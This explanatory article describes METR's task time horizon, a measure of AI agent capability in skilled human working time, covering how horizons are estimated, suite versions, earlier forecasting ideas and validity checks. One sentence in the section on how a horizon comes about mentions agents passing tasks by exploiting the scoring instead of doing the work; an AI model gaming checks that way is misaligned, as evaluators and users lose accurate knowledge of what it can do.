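# The task time horizon as a measure of AI agent capability

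## What a task time horizon is

A task time horizon measures an AI system's capability in human working time. It is the time skilled people need for tasks on which the system has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed the measure in March 2025 and has since published time horizons, or "horizons", for new AI models. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its horizons describe that kind of work.

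### Models, agents and benchmarks

A model, in this setting, is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6. A model alone can answer a question about a program, but it cannot open the file or run the code. For that it needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs its loop of actions. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the work is finished or the attempt reaches a limit on time or text. The model and the scaffold together make up an agent. Strictly, a time horizon belongs to an agent, although charts usually name only the model. The difference matters because the same model can do better in one scaffold than in another.

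A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass. Measuring it for a single task takes repeated attempts, because an agent may solve the task on one try and fail on the next. The success rate for a benchmark is an average over its tasks, and for many benchmarks that average is the only result reported.

Percentage scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. An agent that scores 60 percent on an easy set of tasks may be weaker than one that scores 20 percent on a hard set. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, adds that individual benchmarks saturate more and more quickly, meaning that the best models approach full marks and the scores stop separating them. A test that is hard enough for a 2025 model gives a 2019 model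 a score near zero, so the percentages don't show how far apart the two are. The time horizon is also calculated from success rates on a set of tasks, called a task suite, but it converts them into a length of time, which has a meaning outside the suite.

### From success rates to a horizon

The conversion is easiest to follow on a chart that places tasks along the horizontal axis by how long skilled people took to complete them. In the suite built by Kwa and colleagues, one three-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of four file names belongs to a shell script, a file of commands for the computer. A one-minute task is to look up simple facts in Wikipedia. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of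 the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing financial trades thirtyfold by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

The time axis is logarithmic, so equal distances along it represent equal multiples. One minute is as far from ten minutes as ten minutes is from a hundred. On a linear axis that reached eight hours, all the tasks shorter than a minute would be crowded together at the left edge.

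The vertical axis shows the success rate, from 0 to 100 percent. Each dot is a task, placed at the height of one agent's success rate on it. The dots scatter a good deal, because two tasks that take people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for an AI, but they tend to be high for short tasks and low for long ones. A computer then fits a logistic curve to the dots. This S-shaped curve stays near the top for very short tasks, falls through the middle and levels off near zero. The agent's 50% horizon is the time on the horizontal axis at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

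The same curve gives a horizon for other success rates. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, and it is shorter than the 50% horizon because agents succeed more reliably on shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes. A horizon is therefore incomplete without its success rate, even though the 50% figure has become the one most readers see.

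A horizon is a prediction from a fitted curve, not the longest task an agent has completed or a limit below which it always succeeds. In the paper, OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, but it completed several tasks that take people more than four hours and failed some that take much less than 110 minutes. The suite may not contain a task exactly as long as the horizon. When a newer agent does better at every task length, its whole curve is further to the right, and the distance between the points where the two curves cross the same success rate shows how much longer its horizon is.

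### Human time and machine time

Task length is measured in the working time of a skilled person. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents receive, and derives the task length from the successful attempts. These professionals have an average of about five years of relevant experience, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its current estimates, but they are new to the particular problem. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor, since someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

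The hours in a time horizon are also working hours, not calendar hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, so a one-week horizon means a little under 40 hours of human work rather than the 168 hours in a calendar week.

The agent's running time does not enter the calculation. A task that takes people two hours counts as a two-hour task whether an agent completes it in fifteen minutes or takes all night. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, often writing a piece of code in one go and needing to look up less. It does not publish exact running times, because these vary with the company that serves the model and the details of the set-up.

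A time horizon uses human time to measure how difficult a task is. A horizon of twelve hours does not mean that the agent can work unattended for twelve hours, although the name can suggest this, and METR explicitly rejects that reading on its page. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's results, accepts the same definition and focuses on the choice of scale. He finds that human time matches the difficulty AI systems actually meet well over some ranges of task length and poorly over others.

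### METR and its task suites

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an organisation of about 30 people, whose staff left another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to set up an independent evaluator of leading AI models. Private philanthropies, including the Audacious Project, provide most of its money. The major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help with testing their models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but by then its chart of horizons against release dates had already reached well beyond researchers. The Indian Express reports that Wall Street investors study it.

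Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that groups like METR get access to AI companies only as far as company policy allows, and that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, while it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. This objection is strongest for METR's studies inside companies, where the company can withhold evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted the most important data from one such study. The objection is weaker for the time horizons of public models, because METR releases its analysis code and data, and outsiders can redo the calculation, as Fithian did for 26 AI systems. METR does choose which models to measure, however. It has limited capacity and skips some releases, so its chart is not a complete list of the most capable systems.

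METR has used three versions of its task suite, and a horizon means little without the name of the version behind it:

- TH1.0, from March 2025, has 170 tasks, which take people between one second and 30 hours.
- TH1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, with 31 that take people eight hours or more, where TH1.0 had 14.
- The TH2 tasks, from November 2026, include some that METR expects to take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended.

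A model's measured time horizon can change substantially when the task suite changes. METR (2026), in its announcement of TH1.1, put the 50% horizon of GPT-5 at 214 minutes, up from 138 minutes on TH1.0. The estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. METR describes the new estimates as generally within the range of error of the old ones, and it considers the newer suite an improvement. But a reader who compares one model's TH1.0 figure with another model's TH1.1 figure could mistake a change of tasks for a difference between the models.

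### From two seconds to a working week

The oldest model on METR's chart is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimate its 50% horizon at two seconds, about the time a programmer needs to pick the right file name from a short list. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

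The latest horizons come from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added longer tasks to the suite for this update and also tested models on work that calls for judgment, where the results were weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is second-hand and rounded, and has no success rate or interval, so it is safer to treat it as an order of magnitude than as a measurement.

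The measured time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to roughly 40 hours seven years later, a factor of about 70,000, or about sixteen doublings. The two figures come from different task sets. METR never re-measured GPT-2 on TH1.1, partly because such an old model would need significant changes to the scaffold, so its figure still comes from TH1.0. The ratio gives a fair idea of the progress, but its exact size depends on how well tasks of a few seconds and tasks of several days fit on one scale.

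### How a horizon comes about

An evaluator first has to decide whether human time is a good enough stand-in for difficulty, an idea that forecasters were discussing before METR turned it into a measurement. Someone then has to choose the tasks, check them and time people doing them. After that, the agent attempts each task several times, and the evaluator scores the attempts and looks for passes the agent got by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. METR says that running and checking the attempts typically takes at least one to two weeks for one new model.

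The evaluator then fits the curve and reads the horizon from it. The method assumes a particular shape for the curve, so the evaluator has to check that shape against the data. The evaluator can also compare the result with one from item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates a question's difficulty from test-takers' answers. The next step is to estimate the uncertainty, which grows quickly once an agent can solve nearly every task in the suite. The final report should give the horizon in hours, along with the success rate, the task suite, the agent and the uncertainty interval.

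## Earlier ideas of horizon length in AI forecasting

AI forecasters wrote about horizons before METR measured one. A 2020 forecast used the word for how much experience a model needs in order to learn. A short 2023 essay came much closer to METR's measure by comparing AI systems with human experts who have a limited time for each task. In November 2024, four months before it proposed the time horizon, METR ran its own comparison, in which people and agents worked on the same tasks for the same number of hours. All of these approaches lead to statements about "two hours" or "one month", but these durations mean something different in each approach.

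### Effective horizon length

Cotra (2020) wrote the draft *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She tried to estimate when it would become affordable to train a transformative AI model, meaning one that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She used biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation the training would need, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

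Training improves a model through a very large number of small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Cotra's "effective horizon length" is the amount of data the model has to process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change made it better or worse. She measures it in subjective seconds, which are seconds of experience at a human pace. GPT-3's training text, for example, amounts to about 3,000 subjective years, roughly the time a person would need to read it at normal speed.

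The simplest way to picture horizon length is as the length of a feedback loop. A person balancing a pole on one hand learns within a second whether a movement helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later forum post, gives these two examples and puts the difference at a factor of up to 100 million. Cotra's full definition, quoted in the AI Futures Project's blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon*, includes delay, but also sparse or noisy feedback and rare situations that matter a great deal.

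An effective horizon can therefore be much shorter than the task. Cotra gives the example of a model that handles customer service calls. A call lasts a few minutes, but the model mostly has to learn to produce sensible English and reply suitably to the last remark, and it can get feedback on both almost immediately. She also cites OpenAI's system for the computer game Dota, where by her figures a typical game takes about 20 minutes. The system reached a high standard with a training horizon of only about two minutes, because its quick combat skills made up for mediocre strategy. METR's task length, by contrast, always covers the whole task.

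### How the horizon enters the compute estimate

In Cotra's formula, the horizon is a plain multiplier:

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. The last term, KPᵅ, is the number of horizons' worth of data training requires. It grows with the number of parameters, P, at a rate Cotra estimated from earlier results in machine learning.

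She works through the case of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With her values of 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, the estimate is:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)⁰·⁸ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training costs about $200 million. If the same skill had a horizon of 1,000 hours instead of one, H would be 3.6 million seconds and every other term would stay the same. The estimates of compute and cost would both rise a thousandfold, to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and about $200 billion.

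Cotra divides the possible horizons for a transformative model into three bands, each spanning a factor of 1,000 in subjective time.

| Band | Effective horizon length | Middle of the band | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

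Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band, but this appears to be a slip, since only 1.7 weeks fits the equal widths she describes. The median compute requirements come from probability distributions and she rounds them heavily, so they rise roughly 3,000-fold per band rather than exactly 1,000-fold, and about ten-million-fold from the short band to the long one.

Cotra did not measure H for a transformative model, and she calls its value her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills quickly, as humans do. Evolution selected for this ability over generations that lasted months or years, so it could take a comparable amount of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better. The horizon could be shorter because human raters can reward behaviour today that they expect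 to have good results much later. Models might also solve long problems by chaining short steps of reasoning, or apply what they learn on short tasks to longer ones.

The effective horizon depends heavily on the mixture, as a calculation in the draft shows. It assumes that a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to horizons of 32 years. The effective horizon of the whole problem is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. Cotra had no data that could settle which was closer to the truth.

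Later checks of her forecast do not settle it either. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a comparison with real data found Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. That error is about how much compute developers would have, not how much they would need, which is what H concerns.

### Ngo's t-AGI

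Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, argues that a single threshold becomes less useful as AI systems approach it, and proposes a continuous scale. In his terms, a t-AGI is a system that outperforms the majority of human experts on most cognitive tasks when those experts have time t for each one. His examples include:

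- **One second:** answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
- **One minute:** answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, justifying an opinion.
- **One hour:** sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions.
- **One day:** negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers.
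- **One month:** founding a startup, writing a new operating system, making novel scientific discoveries.
- **One year:** basically everything, since people can almost always divide longer projects into smaller parts.

The time limit applies only to the experts. Ngo does not limit how long the AI runs or how many copies of it work on the task, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. METR's time horizon also leaves out the agent's running time.

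Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. In the discussion under his post, he guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, an answer he described as very haphazard. That growth rate implies a doubling about every five and a half months. Kwa and colleagues later measured a doubling time of about seven months for the 50% horizon. The two figures are close, but the 50% horizon is a much less demanding measure than Ngo's t, so the result doesn't confirm his guess.

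### Why a one-hour AGI is more than a one-hour horizon

The largest difference is breadth. A 1-hour AGI has to do better than doctors at diagnosis and lawyers at legal opinions, and Ngo's list for that duration also includes therapy and learning the rules of new games. A one-hour 50% horizon on METR's suite covers only software and related technical work. Kwa and colleagues took their one-month milestone partly from Ngo, but they state that they are forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a 1-month AGI. They add that abilities in different areas have tended to improve together, so a system with such a horizon may still be quite general.

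The standard for success also differs. An agent succeeds on a METR task if it reaches a pass mark, even if many experts would have done better, whereas a t-AGI has to beat most experts. On an open-ended task such as writing an article, the t-AGI standard rises with t, because experts produce better articles in a day than in an hour.

The measures also differ in the success rate they require. An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour has an even chance of failing a one-hour task. Ngo's definition requires success on "most" tasks, which could mean only slightly more than half, but forecasters who used his scale meant something stricter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who posted his own projection under Ngo's essay, explained that his figures were for systems able to do "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks" of a given length or less. He ruled out the much weaker reading that an AI could do at least one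 task of that length. METR's 50% horizon lies between these two standards.

One of Ngo's predictions shows how much the measures can differ. He gave better than even odds that, by the end of 2025, neural networks would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the spring of that year, but this figure alone would not have shown that the prediction had come true. The title of *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, refers to the same gap.

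Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on the post, raised a problem that affects every scale based on human time. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because he had spent years building the intuitions behind his answers. Byrnes suggested limiting the comparison to people who start with only the knowledge widely available on the internet. Ngo replied that the research itself was the long task, and that choosing questions to match one expert's past work made the comparison unfair. METR partly avoids this problem by choosing skilled people who have not already spent months on the particular problem, but the time it measures still excludes the years of training behind their general skill.

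Byrnes also doubted that tasks of the same length would be equally hard for AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, and he thought AI could soon do it. He thought language models could never do a month of original research on a new type of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, without new algorithms. Ngo accepted that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected the dates to be closer together than someone without his framework would predict. He also thought AI would take much longer to match the summary a typical expert could write in a month than to produce a passable one. They disagreed about how much of a task's difficulty its length captures, and METR's measure depends on this as much as Ngo's does.

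### Equal time budgets in RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, gives people and agents equal time and compares their scores. Its seven tasks come from machine-learning research engineering. One is to make a training script run faster without changing what it does, and another is to repair a language model whose word embeddings have been scrambled. The tasks have no natural end point, so participants try to get the best score they can. Kwa and colleagues note that the human experts were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

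The best agents of late 2024 scored higher than the experts when each had two hours, but lower when each had 32. The 32 hours are a total over several attempts, since a single human attempt lasted at most eight hours. The reversal suggests that the agents reached a decent result quickly but gained less than people from additional time. AI Futures Project describes the same pattern for tasks beyond an agent's horizon, where human scores keep rising with more time and AI scores level off. The agents tested are now about two years old, and the results are useful here mainly for the method.

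The "two hours" in RE-Bench is the time that the agent and the human experts each spend working, while a two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours to complete. Beating the experts at two hours therefore does not give an agent a two-hour horizon. When METR reused the RE-Bench tasks to measure time horizons, it counted each as an eight-hour task and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent could beat the experts at the two-hour point but miss this pass mark, and so be recorded as failing an eight-hour task.

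Equal time budgets are closer to Ngo's idea, because both use experts with limited time as the standard. Unlike Ngo, RE-Bench also limits the agent's time, so it is better suited to measuring how much people and agents gain from extra hours, which a time horizon cannot measure.

### What METR took from the earlier work

Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing to describe AI capability by a human time horizon, and mention Carlsmith and Cotra for similar concepts. The credit to Ngo is accurate. AI Futures Project calls Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons that it knows of, but it too traces its use of the term more to Ngo than to her.

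In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues credit Carlsmith and Cotra with developing the framework that relates training compute to effective horizon length, but this description fits Carlsmith's work less closely. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to run a system that performs tasks as well as the brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He left aside when it would become feasible to train such systems and referred readers to Cotra's investigation. His work informs F in her formula, which is a separate term from the effective horizon length, H. She centres F on 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain.

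Cotra's horizon could still affect the one METR measures. AI Futures Project uses her idea to explain why agents do worse on long tasks. In its account, most of their training consists of predicting the next piece of text and other short exercises that are easy to grade, while people also grow up with projects that last weeks or years. How much training on long tasks an agent needs is still disputed. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, Kokotajlo estimated that training AGI would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, and he understood Cotra and others to estimate roughly 10³⁶. He expected training mostly on short tasks, with a little adjustment on longer ones, to be enough. The growth of METR's horizons since then is at best weak evidence for his side, because developers have also been adding longer tasks to their training, and a horizon measured on the finished agent does not show how long the feedback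 loops in its training were.

| Measure | What is timed | Who is timed | Threshold | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's effective horizon length | Experience needed to judge a small change to a model | The model in training, in subjective seconds | A given level of confidence that the change helped or hurt | Assumed, anywhere from one second to 32 years |
| Ngo's t-AGI | Time allowed for a task | Human experts | The AI beats most experts on most cognitive tasks | Judged informally |
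| RE-Bench time budgets | Time spent working on a task | People and agents | No fixed threshold; the higher score at equal time leads | Measured |
| METR's 50% horizon | Time needed to complete a task | Skilled people, mostly on successful attempts | Predicted success rate of 50 percent | Estimated from mostly measured human times and agents' results |

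## Deciding whether human time is the right scale

A percentage score on one set of tasks is a poor predictor of an agent's performance on any other. A time horizon can apply more widely, but only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. It is a fairly good guide on METR's software tasks but a poor one on some other benchmarks, so a horizon calculated from those would mean little.

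### What percentage scores cannot compare

Most benchmarks contain tasks of similar difficulty, often from a single field. METR researcher David Rein explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, that this makes it hard for any one benchmark to track progress over many years before it saturates. Rein worked on GPQA, a set of roughly PhD-level science questions, which he considered mostly saturated by the time of the interview.

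A harder benchmark then replaces the old one, and scores start again near the bottom. OSWorld, for example, tests whether agents can use ordinary desktop programs to carry out tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5 percent of the tasks in its verified edition. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduced a successor in June with harder tasks, of which the same model completes 20.6 percent at best.

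The way benchmark makers choose tasks can distort the scores further. Kwa and colleagues cite HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered the questions against the best language models of the time. A low first score on such a benchmark is partly a product of the filter, and comparing models with people on it is unfair to the models, because the makers selected for models' weaknesses but not for people's. METR's suite has a milder form of this problem. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, says that its staff mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years, and that this could bias the selection even though they try to be equally fair to models and people.

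Results from Kwa and colleagues on METR's own first suite show how narrow the range is in which a set of tasks separates models:

| Model | Success on 66 tasks of up to 30 seconds | Success on 97 tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | Not run, counted as 0% |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% |

The short tasks separate GPT-2 from GPT-3, but GPT-4 passes nearly all of them. GPT-3 passes none of the long tasks, which separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither set of tasks could show how far a 2026 model is ahead of GPT-2. An average over all the tasks would give every model a score, but that score would depend on the suite's mix of short and long tasks.

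### One agent on two suites

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, where the slope describes how fast its predicted success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, its predicted odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task length. The odds are ten to one (91%) on a six-minute task, even on a 60-minute task, and one to ten (9%) on a 600-minute task.

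Now give this agent two suites of ten tasks each. One consists mostly of short tasks and the other mostly of long ones.

| Task length | Predicted success | Tasks in short suite | Expected passes | Tasks in long suite | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 8 | 7.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 600 minutes | 9% | 1 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **7.9** | **10** | **2.1** |

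The agent scores about 79 percent on the short suite and about 21 percent on the long one. Its horizon is 60 minutes on both, apart from random error, because its success rate at each task length is the same in both suites, which differ only in the number of tasks at each length. Comparing percentages from different suites can also rank two agents in the wrong order. A much stronger agent, with a horizon of ten hours and the same slope, would score 59 percent on the long suite, below the weaker agent's 79 percent on the short one.

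The example assumes that six-minute tasks are equally hard for the agent in both suites. If one suite's short tasks were about writing code and the other's about watching videos, the same agent could have a very different horizon on each. The horizon's advantage over a percentage score therefore depends on the empirical claim that human time tracks difficulty for the AI.

### Why time and not another measure of difficulty

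Instead of measuring human time, an evaluator could ask people to rate each task's difficulty from one to ten, or record what share of people succeed at it. In the AXRP interview, Rein says he expects both measures to reflect mainly how much expertise a task needs, which ordinary benchmarks already cover. By that standard, the models of 2025 looked very capable because they could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, yet they still often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, so a task's measured length depends less on the training it requires and more on the work itself. Rein's intuition is that this measure is closer to the number of actions a task requires, although he calls the question very much open.

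Human success rates also depend heavily on who attempts the task and why they stop. A baseliner may fail because of one unfamiliar tool, or give up early to move on to a task where they are more likely to earn a bonus. Rein considers a success much more informative than a failure, since it shows that someone can complete the task in a certain time.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that timing only capable people could give tasks of different difficulty similar times. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Byrnes raised a similar problem with Ngo's scale, noting the years of study behind a physicist's one-second answer. Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. This is sensible for language models, which learn a lot of specialist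 knowledge from their training text, but it assumes that knowledge is not what limits them. Rein acknowledges that METR has not tried every alternative. The case for human time depends on how well it predicts what agents can do.

### How well task length predicts success

Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and compared the averages with the logarithm of task length. Average success falls as tasks get longer, and a straight line fits the relationship with an R² of about 0.83. This means that the logarithm of task length accounts for about 83% of the variance in average success across tasks.

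That relationship is strong partly because the tasks vary so widely in length. Nearly every model since GPT-4 passes the tasks that take a few seconds, and most models almost never pass the eight-hour ones. A line between such extremes can fit well even if success varies a lot among tasks of similar length. The paper also notes that success drops sharply between tasks shorter than a minute and longer ones. The short tasks are single questions with a simple prompt, while the longer ones require an agent to work with files and commands, so some of the drop may come from the change in the kind of task.

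Models also tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between them. This matters because a single scale of difficulty makes sense only if different models fail at broadly the same tasks. But the correlation doesn't show that human time is the right scale, because models could share a weakness that people lack, such as poor image recognition, and all fail at tasks that people find trivial. In the interview, Filan pointed out that the correlation is much higher among models from GPT-4 onward than among earlier ones. Rein did not know why, and could not rule out that differences in the scaffolds were responsible.

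Nguyen and Fithian check human time against newer data, METR's TH1.1 results. Their statistical model estimates how hard each task is for AI, largely from which systems passed it, and they compare these estimates with human time. (*BRIDGE* (2026) also learns difficulty from models' results, and uses it to predict human times for tasks that nobody has timed.) Human time predicts AI difficulty well over the whole suite, but difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. An increase in horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

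The way METR times people may contribute to this flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead adds as much time to an easy task as to a hard one, which makes the difference between them harder to see.

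### What length leaves out

Tasks of the same length can differ in ways that affect an agent's success. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation is new, whether a mistake is irreversible, and whether the task uses up a limited resource. With each additional factor, the average success rate fell about eight percentage points further below what task length alone would predict. The tasks averaged 3.2 factors and none had more than eight, but they estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Measuring tasks by length alone is therefore likely to overstate what agents can do on much real work.

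The size of this effect is uncertain, because METR's staff chose factors they expected to be hard for the models of the time. People also disagree about what counts as messy. Rein mentions a colleague who would call none of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them all and the instructions state what to do.

A small experiment in the same paper shows how much a task's difficulty can differ between people and models. METR took several real problems from one of its own software projects and gave them to three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1). One problem, which required simple comments across ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all 30 attempts. Another took a maintainer five minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it on all five tries.

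The models' results look different if an outside contractor sets the task length, as in METR's usual method. The contractor needed 93 minutes for the comments, so the models' failures are to be expected. The unexpected result is now Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistent success on a problem that took a contractor 69 minutes in a slightly different version, because that model's 50% horizon was only about 29 minutes. Kwa and colleagues offer a plausible reason for such cases. Contractors often didn't know the tools that the project used, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real project. A task can therefore take people a long time because of something that is easy for a model. With so few tasks, the experiment mainly shows that the result depends on whose time the evaluator uses.

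The most puzzling counterexample comes from SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork that paid more than $1 million in total. In his note for METR, Kwa reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. This is unexpected because longer jobs should generally cost more and be harder for agents. Kwa regards price as a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours and writes that he still doesn't know why there is no correlation.

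The weak point in this counterexample is that it uses price as a proxy for human time. Clients may also pay for urgency or rare skills, and they can misjudge a job. Without timed attempts at the same jobs, it is impossible to tell whether price was a poor measure of time or time was a poor measure of difficulty. Either way, a horizon calculated from these prices would be meaningless.

Nguyen and Fithian cite two results that are harder to dismiss because they directly concern whether human time predicts AI success. METR found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time predicted success weakly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A weak relationship is a more serious problem for the scale than a short horizon. METR's horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software,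 but that difference alone doesn't count against the scale, because an agent that is much worse in one field can still succeed more often on that field's shorter tasks than on its longer ones.

### OSWorld 2.0 as a borderline case

*OSWORLD 2.0* has 108 tasks that span ordinary office work and specialist software. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's rules, find the right amounts in receipts and bank records, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Two annotators gave each task a time range, such as two to five hours, and *OSWORLD 2.0* combined the midpoints into a single estimate.

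| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5, fully completed | Claude Opus 4.7, fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Both models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, as the time-horizon method requires. But GPT-5.5 completes only about a quarter of even the shortest tasks. Its curve would cross 50 percent somewhere below the task lengths that the benchmark covers well, so finding that point means extending the curve beyond the data.

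A rough calculation shows how unreliable that would be. Suppose typical tasks in the first, third and fourth rows take 20, 110 and 150 minutes. A logistic curve through GPT-5.5's results in the first and third rows crosses 50 percent at about 16 seconds, while a curve through the first and fourth rows crosses it between five and six minutes. The second estimate is about 20 times the first, and it relies on a fourth-row result of one completed task out of 21. The 16-second estimate is also hard to believe, because the leading agents complete around 80 percent of the tasks in the original OSWorld, where the median task takes people about two minutes. A 20 percent horizon would fall within the range of the data, but it would also be imprecise because so few tasks were completed.

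Partial credit does not solve the problem. GPT-5.5 earns 49.5 percent of the available points on average, so a horizon based on points would look far longer than one based on finished tasks. Kwa and colleagues tried scoring their own suite by points and concluded that this overstates the horizons of recent models, because earning half the points on a task is usually easier than matching a person's result in half of attempts.

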